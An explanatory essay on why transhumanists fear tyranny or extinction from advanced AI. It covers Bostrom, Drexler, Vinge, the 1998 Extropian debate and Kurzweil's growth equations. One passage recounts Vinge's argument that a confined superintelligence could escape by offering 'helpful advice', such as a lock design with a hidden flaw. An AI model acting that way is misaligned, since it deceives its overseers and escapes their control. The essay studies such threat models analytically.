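# The Negative Singularity: Why Many Transhumanists Fear Tyranny or Ruin from Advanced AI

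## What transhumanists mean by a good or a bad Singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives, minds and bodies beyond present human limits. Many transhumanists also expect a Singularity, a period in which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world faster and more deeply than people can foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the hopeful version of this expectation. Other transhumanists, who want much the same technologies, think the same events could kill everyone or let a government keep its people under total surveillance permanently.

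Both attitudes appear in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) defined transhumanism as a movement and a field of study. The movement aims to fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by ending aging and making mental and physical enhancement widely available. The field studies the technologies involved, including their "potential dangers." Bostrom judged progress by whether more people become more able to shape themselves and their lives by their own deepest values, and whether those who prefer to stay unenhanced may do so. A tyranny with advanced technology would fail that standard, even if its subjects lived very long lives.

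### Three meanings of one word

People who argue about whether a Singularity would be good often mean different things by the word. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these meanings into three schools, which he named accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil uses the term to mean accelerating change. Under his "law of accelerating returns", each technological advance speeds up the next, so progress is exponential and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version of the claim adds that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions. Figures in Bostrom's FAQ can illustrate this. Estimates of the brain's processing power ran from 10^14 to 10^17 instructions per second, and the fastest computer then under construction, due in 2005, was expected to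 reach about 2 × 10^14. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the gap to the higher estimate (a factor of 500) closes after about nine doublings, or about thirteen and a half years. Exponential forecasts are attractive because even a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's processing power moves the date by only about fifteen years. But this calculation covers only hardware, and Bostrom thought it was harder to predict when the software problem would be solved.

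The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "Singularity" to mean an event horizon, most influentially in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). On this view, once minds smarter than ours exist, the future becomes stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version it becomes wholly unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with chess, where you must play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. But a spectator who cannot guess one move can still bet sensibly on who will win, so the example does not show that the outcome is unpredictable. The futurist David Wood made a similar point in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* with a nuclear bomb wired to a random radioactive decay. Nobody can say when it will go off, but the result will clearly be terrible.

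The idea of an intelligence explosion rests on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Later writers mostly use the term superintelligence for a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, which for Bostrom includes scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He distinguished a weak form, a human-like intellect running very fast, from a strong form that is also smarter in kind. Speed alone would not produce the strong form, just as running a dog's brain a thousand times faster would not make it a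 human brain.

Whether Good's loop runs away depends on how much each improvement yields. Yudkowsky compared the process to nuclear fission. If each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, *k* further improvements of similar size, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and in both cases the process dies out. If *k* is above 1, the sum is infinite, and growth continues until it meets some physical limit. At 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would contain about 117 improvements. The strong claim of this school is that *k* exceeds 1, which Good's definition does not establish. There may also be more than one loop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates AI-driven improvement in software, in chip technology and in chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and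 the production loop the longest, since new factories take time to build.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that progress will keep its old pace even when machines do the research. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took Good's explosion as the core sense of the word. He remarked that academics had largely ignored it, so most discussion took place on internet forums and in popular media.

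Accelerating change encourages optimism because past technical progress has, on the whole, benefited the people now reading about it. Bostrom argued that an average citizen of a rich country lives better than any king of five hundred years ago (a king with pneumonia had no antibiotics), and that new technologies usually get cheaper over time. If these trends continue, more people will enjoy more of these benefits. But a curve of technical power, which includes engineered viruses as well as antibiotics, measures what can be done and not who does it to whom.

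The other two meanings give no such reassurance. If no one can foresee what smarter minds will do, we can't know that they will be kind. An intelligence explosion could also go well or badly, since self-improvement would help a machine reach almost any goal it happened to have. Good opened his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he called it the last invention people need ever make only on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the worry since then has been about that condition.

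Accounts of the Singularity also differ over who becomes superintelligent. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think tank, Amnon Eden (2016) found that accounts of superintelligent machines are often dystopian, while accounts of superintelligent humans, who merge their biology with technology as Kurzweil expects, are usually utopian. This seems to describe the literature accurately, but it is a doubtful guide to safety, because an enhanced human may be a despot, and Bostrom acknowledged that only the wealthy might at first be able to afford intelligence amplification.

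### The positive and the negative case

The science-fiction writer David Brin gave the standard definitions of the two outcomes in a 2004 article, which Wood quotes. Brin describes a positive Singularity as "a phase shift to a higher and more knowledgeable society" in which ordinary people have every opportunity to share in the advances and can choose to improve themselves dramatically. Nothing is compulsory, and there is no great betrayal of the core values of decency. A negative Singularity is one way for a civilisation to destroy itself. In it, "a skyrocket of technological progress does occur", but people alive today would find the result distasteful or even loathsome.

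In Brin's negative case, the technology works. A cure for aging that a regime reserves for loyal subjects would be an example. A nuclear war that ends research before any superintelligence exists would be a catastrophe but not a Singularity, and a world in which AI disappoints would not be a Singularity either. Evidence of rapid progress of the kind Kurzweil collects therefore cannot by itself count against the negative case, which also assumes that progress.

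A weakness of Brin's test is that it relies on the judgment of people today. A villager of 1500 might have found much of modern life loathsome, but we do not think that settles whether modern life is good. A "positive Singularity" is best understood as one that leaves the people who live through it freer and better off by their own standards. But a government able to alter minds could make its subjects approve of it. Brin's clause about compulsion is therefore worth keeping, because people's contentment is poor evidence of a good outcome if nobody could refuse.

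### Who ends up in control

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would cause the extinction of intelligent life or permanently and drastically cripple its potential. The definition covers both extinction and some outcomes in which intelligent life survives. This makes it useful for deciding what deserves attention, but less so for deciding what to do, because a measure that prevents one bad outcome can cause another. Asking who ends up in control helps with that second decision.

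A bad Singularity may leave everyone dead. The plainest example is an engineered disease. Bostrom cited a small team in New York that built the polio virus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. Mice given the virus became paralysed and died. He asked readers to imagine HIV as contagious as the common cold. More powerful design tools would let more people make such a virus, and one careless or murderous group could be enough to cause human extinction.

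A machine with alien goals may be in control instead. In an example close to one of Wood's, people ask a superintelligent system to protect the environment, and it concludes that the human population should shrink. Eden reported that in nearly all careful accounts of the Singularity, the danger is a machine's indifference to humans, not the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films. Alignment is the effort to prevent this by making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Wood pointed out that, before any engineering begins, philosophers, theologians and politicians already disagree widely about what benevolence towards humans would require. This outcome has no sharp border with extinction, since the machine's plan might happen to kill everyone.

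Control may also fall to a few people who command the machines. In a surveillance state, for example, a government's AI systems could read every message and track every face, so that the police arrest the organisers of a protest before they have met. Perfectly aligning these systems with the government's intentions would not help the population, and might make things worse, because the machines would carry out orders that a soldier or clerk might refuse. Bostrom described a related case in which the first superintelligence serves only one person or a small group, such as its programmers or the corporation that paid for it. He counted this as an existential risk even if nobody dies, because at most a tiny fraction of humanity would benefit.

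Permanent totalitarianism means a regime that controls nearly all of life and has removed everything that could end it. Its permanence makes it an existential disaster rather than an ordinary one. It is one form of lock-in, in which some values or rulers can no longer be displaced. Writers on the subject also use the term "singleton" for a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton need not be cruel, since a democratic world government with enough power would be one. Some hope to keep rulers in check through sousveillance, in which ordinary people watch the powerful.

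Finally, many people or other minds may be alive with no one in control. Competition then drives events, and no party can safely stop competing. Bostrom mentioned an unstable arms race between states with advanced nanotechnology. He also considered uploads, which are minds transferred from brains to computers. An upload can reproduce by copying itself, and he warned that resources could quickly become scarce unless somebody regulated this. If one upload and all its copies copied themselves daily, there would be more than a billion after thirty days. Uploads that held back would be outnumbered by those that did not, and all might end up poor though none wanted this. A singleton could impose the necessary regulation, but it could also make a tyranny permanent. Transhumanists who most fear uncontrolled competition and those who most fear dictators can therefore disagree about whether a singleton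 is desirable.

They also differ over priorities. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), a post on his blog dw2, Wood argued that the small number of humans who will control near-human-level AI deserve as much attention as misaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that they mostly do not fear a bleak or dystopian future for humanity, provided that nobody builds an AI that leaves it with no future. If they are right that nobody could control such a machine, a would-be dictator could not use it to rule. But he may be able to take power earlier, with less capable AI. The surveillance state in the example needs only systems that can read, watch and follow instructions, none of which has to be smarter than a person.

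### Why enthusiasts are among the fearful

Many transhumanists both want these technologies and fear them, because they expect them to be immensely powerful. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which the organisation Humanity+ adopted in a revised form in 2009, sets out hopes of overcoming aging and involuntary suffering. It also warns of realistic scenarios that end in the loss of most or all of what people value, and adds that "not all change is progress". Bostrom thought it unduly optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster before humans become posthuman at less than 20 per cent. That figure covers nanotechnology, disease and nuclear war as well as AI, and he admitted that any such estimate is largely subjective. These documents show what leading transhumanists were prepared to sign, but not how many ordinary members agreed.

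How long people expect to live also affects how they see a bad Singularity. On his blog dw2, Wood describes the idea that science could overcome aging well within the lifetimes of many people who are already adults. Someone who believes this has a personal stake in what the world is like in 2100. People living under past tyrannies could hope that their children would see the end of the regime, and their own suffering ended when they died. Someone who expects to live for centuries under a regime that lasts as long has neither consolation.

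The same expectation can also make people more willing to take risks. A sixty-year-old who thinks only superintelligence will cure aging in time loses a great deal with every decade that caution delays it, and may accept a risk that a younger person would refuse.

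## The first warnings, 1986 to 1998

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler gave an early account of how advanced machines could free a government from depending on its people. The book introduced many readers to nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule. It centers on the assembler, a machine too small to see that could build almost anything from common chemicals, including copies of itself. Drexler expected assemblers to bring great wealth and repair aging bodies, but in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction" he also asked what governments would do with them.

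### A state that no longer needs its people

Rulers have always needed other people to grow food, make weapons, pay taxes, keep records and fight. Drexler observed that most people in most states are workers, future workers or people raising future workers. A government that kills or starves too many of them loses its income and its army. This dependence gives subjects some bargaining power, since they can strike, desert, emigrate or hide the harvest.

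Self-replicating machines would remove the need for manual labour. Drexler imagined a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, with each copy doing the same. In ten hours, 36 rounds of doubling would yield more than 68 billion machines. A government that owned the first one could soon have as many factories as its raw materials allowed, without hiring anybody. Advanced AI would then replace engineers, scientists and administrators, and intelligent robots could replace soldiers and police, at which point a general strike would no longer harm the government.

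The outcome depends on whom the state serves. Drexler thought that a democracy which no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or officials might leave them better off, but a regime that exists to exploit its people would have lost its reason to keep them. He pointed out that totalitarian states had killed their own citizens by the millions even while they still needed workers, and that advanced technology would make the killing easier. Vinge later made a similar point in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, writing that governments might decide that "they no longer need citizens".

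Those regimes show that some rulers are willing to kill on this scale, but also that their dependence on labour was a weak limit. It did not save millions of people, so removing it may change less than Drexler feared. Still, even the worst of those regimes kept most of its subjects alive, plausibly in part because it needed their work. Another gap in the argument is that having no use for people is not a motive for killing them. A government might keep them alive out of affection, habit or respect for the law, although they would then depend on its goodwill.

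Drexler's argument requires only machines that can produce goods and keep order without people, so it doesn't depend on the assembler he described, which nobody has built. A ruler funded by oil revenue can already ignore a taxpayers' strike more easily than one funded by income tax. Greater wealth would not by itself remove the danger. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter of a later book that Drexler co-wrote, lists oppression, war and terrorism among the troubles that advanced technology will not automatically stop.

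### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Drexler believed that people could use superhuman machines safely if they confined them or built rules into them. Vinge disagreed. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored, and described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Computers might "wake up" as superhuman minds.
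- Large computer networks might do so together with their users.
- Interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Every route except the biological one depends largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on hardware's steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such intelligence "in thirty years" for thirty years.

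The dates rested on disputed estimates of the brain's power. Vinge reported that at a 1992 workshop, a minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while the majority expected equal hardware in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a gap of that size would take about fifty years, until about 2042. Vinge conceded that with a gap that large, a Singularity might never happen, because engineers would fail to manage the complexity of their own designs and hardware progress would level off.

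But he thought that if a Singularity is possible, it will happen even if every government is terrified of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. Suppose two rival states would both prefer that neither build a superhuman machine. Each can still reason that it must have one if the other builds one, and that building one will bring victory if the other holds back, so both build one.

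This reasoning shows why a ban that relies on trust would fail. An enforced ban might still work, since a state that expects to be caught and punished has less to gain from cheating. Vinge did not discuss that possibility. Enforcement would carry its own risk of tyranny, because the enforcers would need access to every large computer in the world.

Vinge argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. In the minute a master takes to read one message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next. Over some years of the prisoner's time, Vinge wrote, it could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. For example, it might offer the design of a better lock with a flaw that only it understands. The masters could refuse any advice they can't check,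 but they would then lose much of the benefit of having such a prisoner. However, even with so much time to think, a prisoner who has never been able to test a lock may be wrong about how it will behave.

Vinge also considered built-in rules, such as the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He thought any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. Unlike the argument about the prisoner, this one holds only if there are competitors. A world government without rivals could choose the slower, safer machine. It would then own what Vinge called a "willing slave", with a thousand times a person's capabilities. He found it wonderful to imagine this slave granting his readers' every safe wish, but anyone it did not serve would still face the problem Drexler described.

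### Fates worse than extinction

Vinge thought the new era could be "pretty bad". The human race might become extinct, but he thought that this "may not be the scariest possibility", and he pointed to the different ways people treat animals. He found some of the cruder physical abuses implausible. But superhuman minds would still have uses for minds at the human level, to run devices or to serve as components of larger minds. Some of these might only process signals. Others might closely resemble people, but with a dedication to one task that would have put a person in a mental hospital in 1993.

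This differs from Drexler's fear, in which unneeded citizens are like the cart horses that farmers had little reason to keep once they had tractors. Sheepdogs are still useful, so farmers keep them, and generations of breeding have given them a strong desire to herd sheep. A human-like mind that someone had shaped this way might be perfectly content, but its contentment would prove little, just as subjects' approval of their government proves little if the government altered them until they approved.

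Vinge added that these creatures might not be flesh-and-blood humans, only the closest thing to humans left, so he was not strictly predicting that people now alive would be enslaved. How bad his scenario is also depends on whether these creatures would feel anything, which he did not try to settle.

Vinge found a little hope in a principle he remembered from I. J. Good, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which asks people to treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior gains. Rough equals often benefit from treating each other kindly, since either can return a kindness or retaliate against cruelty. Someone who can do neither must hope that the stronger party has other reasons to be kind. The citizens of Drexler's automated state would be in this position with their government.

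Vinge had also hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building machines, but by the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity* he was no longer sure. A reviewer had told him that enhancing individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Eden found that most writers on the Singularity have instead been more hopeful about enhanced humans than about machines.

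Vinge proposed, as one form of enhancement, software that would make a team more effective than its members are separately. It would keep the group on its subject, separate people's expertise from their egos and give everyone the same data. He limited this proposal to teams. In a political meeting, he warned, the automation would "simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules". A team has usually agreed on its goal, but people hold political meetings partly to argue about goals. If a parliament's software rejected irrelevant motions, whoever defined "irrelevant" could prevent any debate on the government's budget. A human chairman can try the same trick, but the members can argue with him or replace him. The danger Vinge described doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but he mentioned it only in parentheses and did not develop it.

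Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. If people could live as long as the universe, their minds would have to grow, because a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. Minds might also copy parts of themselves and merge with others. Vinge wrote that this fits many of our happiest dreams from one angle but looks a lot like his worst case from another, and he concluded that the new era might not fit ideas of good and evil at all. Merging makes it hard to call a Singularity positive or negative, because "better off by their own standards" assumes that people remain distinct from one another. This problem matters less for tyranny, in which the ruler and the subjects are still separate people.

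Vinge later turned against the comparison with animals. In an essay for a 1996 British science-fiction convention, he noted that many people fear superhuman minds because they know how humans treat animals. He preferred to compare the new minds to bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria exchange genes, so a losing strain's useful genes can survive in other strains, and when a company fails, its staff and knowledge can move elsewhere. Minds without firm boundaries might compete in the same way, with the losers still taking part, and such a world need not be cruel. This is somewhat reassuring, but the staff of a bankrupt company survive because they are separate people with lives outside it. The comparison also gives little indication of how the new minds would treat humans who had not joined them.

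### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, tried to focus the scattered conversations about the Singularity on Vinge's version of it. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Drexler and Good were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and the discussion continued from 6 to 20 September on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group. The debate appeared again in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* under the names of Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013). Most of the comments concerned how quickly change would come and whether anyone could foresee it. Few discussed tyranny directly, but several of their arguments bear on it.

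Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, worried about how the idea of the Singularity affected people who believed in it. In a warning that the Australian writer Damien Broderick quoted in the debate, Sandberg said he thought the most dangerous version was the one in which people turn into something completely unknowable, because it is so overwhelming. Discussions of it often stop at the remark that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to the will of God. People come to see the event as destiny and feel helpless. Bostrom added that if we could know nothing about the world after a Singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it a good one. Someone who believes that the outcome is unknowable is also unlikely to ask who is building the machines or paying for them.

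The programmer Hal Finney (1998) argued that even a vast difference in intelligence leaves some behaviour predictable. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it flees from large animals, and this sometimes saves it from a net. Humans might similarly predict a few simple things about superior minds. This offers limited comfort, because a butterfly that can dodge a net has no defence against insecticide. A human dictator with powerful machines is much easier to understand than a superior mind, since people have long experience of dictators.

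On the same email list, Vinge retreated somewhat, claiming only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This leaves room for planning, though perhaps not much time. He thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely outcome. The second most likely, in his view, was that there would be no Singularity because people would never learn to manage very complex software. In his replies to the comments, he said that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

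Brin was confident that the future would not resemble *Blade Runner* or any other cyberpunk dystopia. He argued that worlds with massive technology cannot sustain themselves without better accountability to match. He held that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on people holding one another to account, which requires open flows of information, a theme also found in his book *The Transparent Society*. He saw three possible futures: some form of Singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat into a more traditional society that discourages bold exploration.

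This view has some merit. Rulers who punish criticism often do not hear about their mistakes, and more powerful technology makes those mistakes more harmful. The Soviet Union silenced its critics for most of its history and collapsed after almost seventy years. But seventy years is a lifetime, and Brin's second possibility, a dystopia that destroys itself, is hardly reassuring. Vinge replied that he found self-destruction all too plausible, and that a Singularity would not rule out the destruction of humanity either.

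Brin's own account of history also weakens his argument. He observed that most past cultures repressed individualism and suspicion of authority because these threatened the stable order on which ruling classes depended. Unaccountable rule has therefore been common and often durable, so he has to claim that advanced technology makes it less so. But technology might make it more durable, because a regime with reliable machines to inspect its reactors and count its harvests could discover many of its mistakes without allowing a free press.

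Other commentators doubted that superhuman minds could do without everyone else. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford thought that any small group that raced ahead would still depend on the rest of humanity for its physical needs. Vinge answered that such beings would plausibly soon have an infrastructure of their own. They were disagreeing about the limit Drexler described, which is that people can refuse to work as long as the machines or their owners need human miners and electricians. More and Benford gave good reasons to expect this dependence to last for some time, but not to expect it to be permanent.

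Sandberg asked whether one small group could get far ahead of everyone else. He noted that if a group's knowledge builds on itself faster than it spreads to others, the differences between groups grow exponentially. If progress were fast enough, a modest lead might become overwhelming. A leader two years ahead of a rival is four times as capable if both double their capabilities every year, but almost 17 million times as capable if both double them every month.

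But dominance requires more than a lead, according to Sandberg. No other technology can be capable of stopping the dominant one, and even hiding and infiltration must fail against it. Its owner must be able to detect rivals' attempts to develop anything similar, be far enough ahead to prevent them, and be willing to use the technology even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally. Nuclear weapons failed this test because the United States could not control their development worldwide. Sandberg thought superintelligence would probably fail it too, because there would be competing groups and early prototypes. He also argued that a small group would not have specialists in every field it needed and would have to grow to hire them.

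These are strong objections to the idea that a lone inventor could conquer the world, but they are weaker when applied to a large state, which already employs many specialists and may watch its people closely enough to notice a rival project. AI that could do the work of specialists would weaken the objections further. Sandberg acknowledged that he had made few assumptions about ways of amplifying intelligence.

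### Whose values the machine would have

Bostrom's comment in the debate was more optimistic about control than Vinge's essay had been. He argued that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. It would not rebel to pursue a worthier goal, he thought, because that tendency is at most a feature of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that it is hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He suggested that the world would probably settle into one of a fairly small number of final states. Each would contain as much as possible of something that many of the most influential people valued when the first superintelligence was created.

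If Bostrom was right, the outcome depends on who creates the superintelligence. One built by a medical charity might cure diseases, while one built by a secret police force would pursue the force's goals far more effectively than its officers could. Its intelligence would not make it kinder, because he held that intelligence does not change a mind's basic goals. The wishes of people without influence would count only if the influential happened to care about them. His argument is therefore a reason not to fear that a machine will turn on its makers, but it should reassure only people who trust those makers.

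It may also be unclear who the creators are. The engineers who write the machine's goals, the company that employs them and the government that could seize its computers might all want different things. In a message to the Extropians' list that December, Bostrom (1998) argued that a superintelligence could work out people's moral system, even if it showed only in how they used words such as "good" and "right". This would help the machine interpret badly worded instructions, but it would not solve the problem of a dictator who intended harm.

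The choice of creators matters most if the result is a singleton, because no outside power would be left to correct a bad one. In November, Bostrom (1998) had explained that a singleton would avoid wasting resources on a global scale, but that the hypothesis did not specify what goals this efficiency would serve.

Yudkowsky proposed to take the choice away from the creators by having programmers make an AI seek correct answers, "not a particular set of answers". He assumed that moral questions have true answers, and that a superintelligence would be better than humans at finding and acting on them. He declared that he would side with the Singularity if he had to choose between it and humanity. He conceded that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality is arbitrary. A practical objection is that a dictator has no reason to build a machine that might conclude he should not rule.

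Others on the list decided to build the machine themselves. A member signing as den Otter (1998) urged the others to acquire wealth "by any effective means" and set up their own superintelligence research facility. Anyone who trusts only himself, including a dictator, can reason this way. Each competitor then has a motive to hurry, which makes the serious mistake that Bostrom mentioned more likely. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge imagined two countries with military programs to build superhuman minds, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the final hours of the race, when both take very big chances. He thought this might be a real extinction event.

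## Kurzweil's case for a good Singularity, 1999 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil agreed with Vinge that nobody could stop the race to build smarter machines, but he expected it to make people healthier, richer and far more intelligent. He was already well known as an inventor, notably of a reading machine for the blind, and he presented his forecasts as the results of a method. He published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, set out the theory with its equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), and published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

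In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil called the coming period "neither utopian nor dystopian". But he also forecast there that people will live as long as they want and gain power over their fates, so his neutrality is hard to take literally. He seems to have meant that the change would be too deep for either word to fit, and that it would bring serious dangers along with the benefits.

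### The law of accelerating returns

The law starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so each advance shortens the wait for the following one. For example, they design faster chips on the fastest computers available. In a second loop, people spend more on computers as they become better value, and the extra spending speeds up research. Kurzweil treated biological evolution as the earlier part of the same process. In his account, the first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands, after which technology continued the process at a faster pace.

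His best evidence concerns computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On his scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines relied on five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, applies only to integrated circuits.

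### The equations

Kurzweil's model begins with two assumptions. Computing power per unit of cost, *V*, is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge in turn accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*, because better computers help engineers learn faster. Together these mean that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself:

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, and therefore *W* = *W*₀ e^(*kt*)

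This is ordinary exponential growth. If *k* is 7 per cent a year, knowledge doubles about every ten years, and computing power doubles with it.

Doubling times in his data kept getting shorter, however, so he added a third variable, *N*, for spending on computation. He assumed that spending grows exponentially too, at some rate *g*, and that new knowledge depends on all the computing in use, which is *N* times *V*. The equation becomes:

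d*W*/d*t* = *k* e^(*gt*) *W*, and therefore *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]

The exponent itself grows exponentially here, which is why Kurzweil called this a double exponential. If *k* and *g* are both 7 per cent, knowledge grows at 7 per cent a year at first, about 14 per cent after ten years and about 28 per cent after twenty.

The last line of algebra in his essay mistakenly raises one exponential to a power proportional to time, so the exponent grows only with the square of time, much more slowly than his assumptions imply. The error matters little because the formula he fitted to the historical data is a true double exponential. That formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. It also yields his forecasts that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049.

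The outcome depends almost entirely on the assumption about how knowledge grows. If ideas get harder to find, so that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional only to the square root of existing knowledge, *W* eventually grows with the square of time and the explosion never comes. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of existing knowledge, *W* becomes infinite on a particular date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the Singularity is named after such a point, where a mathematical function breaks down. But Kurzweil's equations contain no such point. He wrote that growth would stay finite and would only look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced their minds.

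### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is his prediction of about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. It comes from a separate estimate that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, it reaches 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Counting each decade at its closing rate gives 20 years of progress for the first decade, 40 for the second and 10,240 for the tenth, for a total of 20,460 over the century.

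This method overstates the total because the rate reaches its closing value only at the end of each decade. A continuous count gives about 14,800 years. The same method explains Kurzweil's remark that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years. Two decades at the closing rates of 2 and 4, plus half a decade at 8, add up to exactly 100 years of progress, but a continuous count puts the time needed at about 30 years.

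These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about what a "year of progress" is. Progress in general has no unit of measurement, as computing speed does. Kurzweil measured it by the time between paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes in how people approach a problem, but which changes count as fundamental is a matter of judgment. He estimated that all the progress of the twentieth century, from the first aeroplane to the web, would have taken only 20 or 25 years at the rate of 2000.

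### Objections to the law

The most common objection is that exponential growth always levels off. Rabbits that reach a new country multiply until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil agreed that each particular technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then leveling off. He expected Moore's law itself to end by 2019. But he argued that as one technology nears its limit, the pressure to find another increases, and that three-dimensional circuits would replace flat chips just as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. He considered the final physical limit very distant. In a Q&A about *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the capacity of an ideal two-pound computer at 10^42 calculations per second, ten million billion times that of all human brains together.

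Four handovers are encouraging but few, and pressure to find a successor doesn't guarantee that one exists. Airliners became much faster until about 1960, but most have flown at roughly the same speed since, even though passengers would still like to arrive sooner. Kurzweil could answer that aircraft are not information technology. That would defend the law for computers but make it harder to extend to everything else, which he hoped to do by turning manufacturing and medicine into branches of information technology.

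Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, suggested that Moore's law was just a set of expectations and goals within the industry. On this view, chip-makers hit the target because they all plan for it, and they could one day stop. Kurzweil pointed out that the trend is older than the industry and goes back to the tabulating machines of the 1890 census. This is a good reply to Isaac's explanation of the past, but it gives less assurance about the future, because a modern chip factory is so expensive that investors must expect some demand for the next generation of chips before they build one.

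Critics have more reason to distrust the longest curve, which runs from the first life to the personal computer. Kurzweil's graph plots how long ago each milestone happened against how long people or nature took to reach the next one. Anyone who picks the milestones can make progress appear to accelerate by listing many recent inventions and few ancient ones. Kurzweil replied in *The Six Epochs* that the result does not depend on his choice of milestones, because the same acceleration appears when he combines fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar".

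That answers the charge that he picked events to suit his argument, but all fifteen lists come from modern people, who know far more about the last five centuries than about any five centuries of the Stone Age. The graph also has a bias that no choice of list can remove, because the gap after a milestone can't be longer than the time from that milestone to today. The gap after an event 500 years ago can be at most 500 years, while the gap after one 500 million years ago can be a million times as long. The gaps would therefore shorten somewhat toward the present even if the pace of change had been steady.

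Other doubts concern the step from fast computers to minds. Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone was not enough, and he expected scientists to learn the software of intelligence by scanning the brain. He thought this was manageable because the genome, which specifies the brain's initial design, contains only about a hundred million bytes of information after repetition is removed. When the physicist Roger Penrose proposed that structures inside neurons perform quantum computation, Kurzweil doubted it but calculated that it would hardly matter. If each neuron were a thousand times more complex than he had assumed, computers would reach the brain's capacity about nine years later, and a factor of a billion would delay them by only about 24 years.

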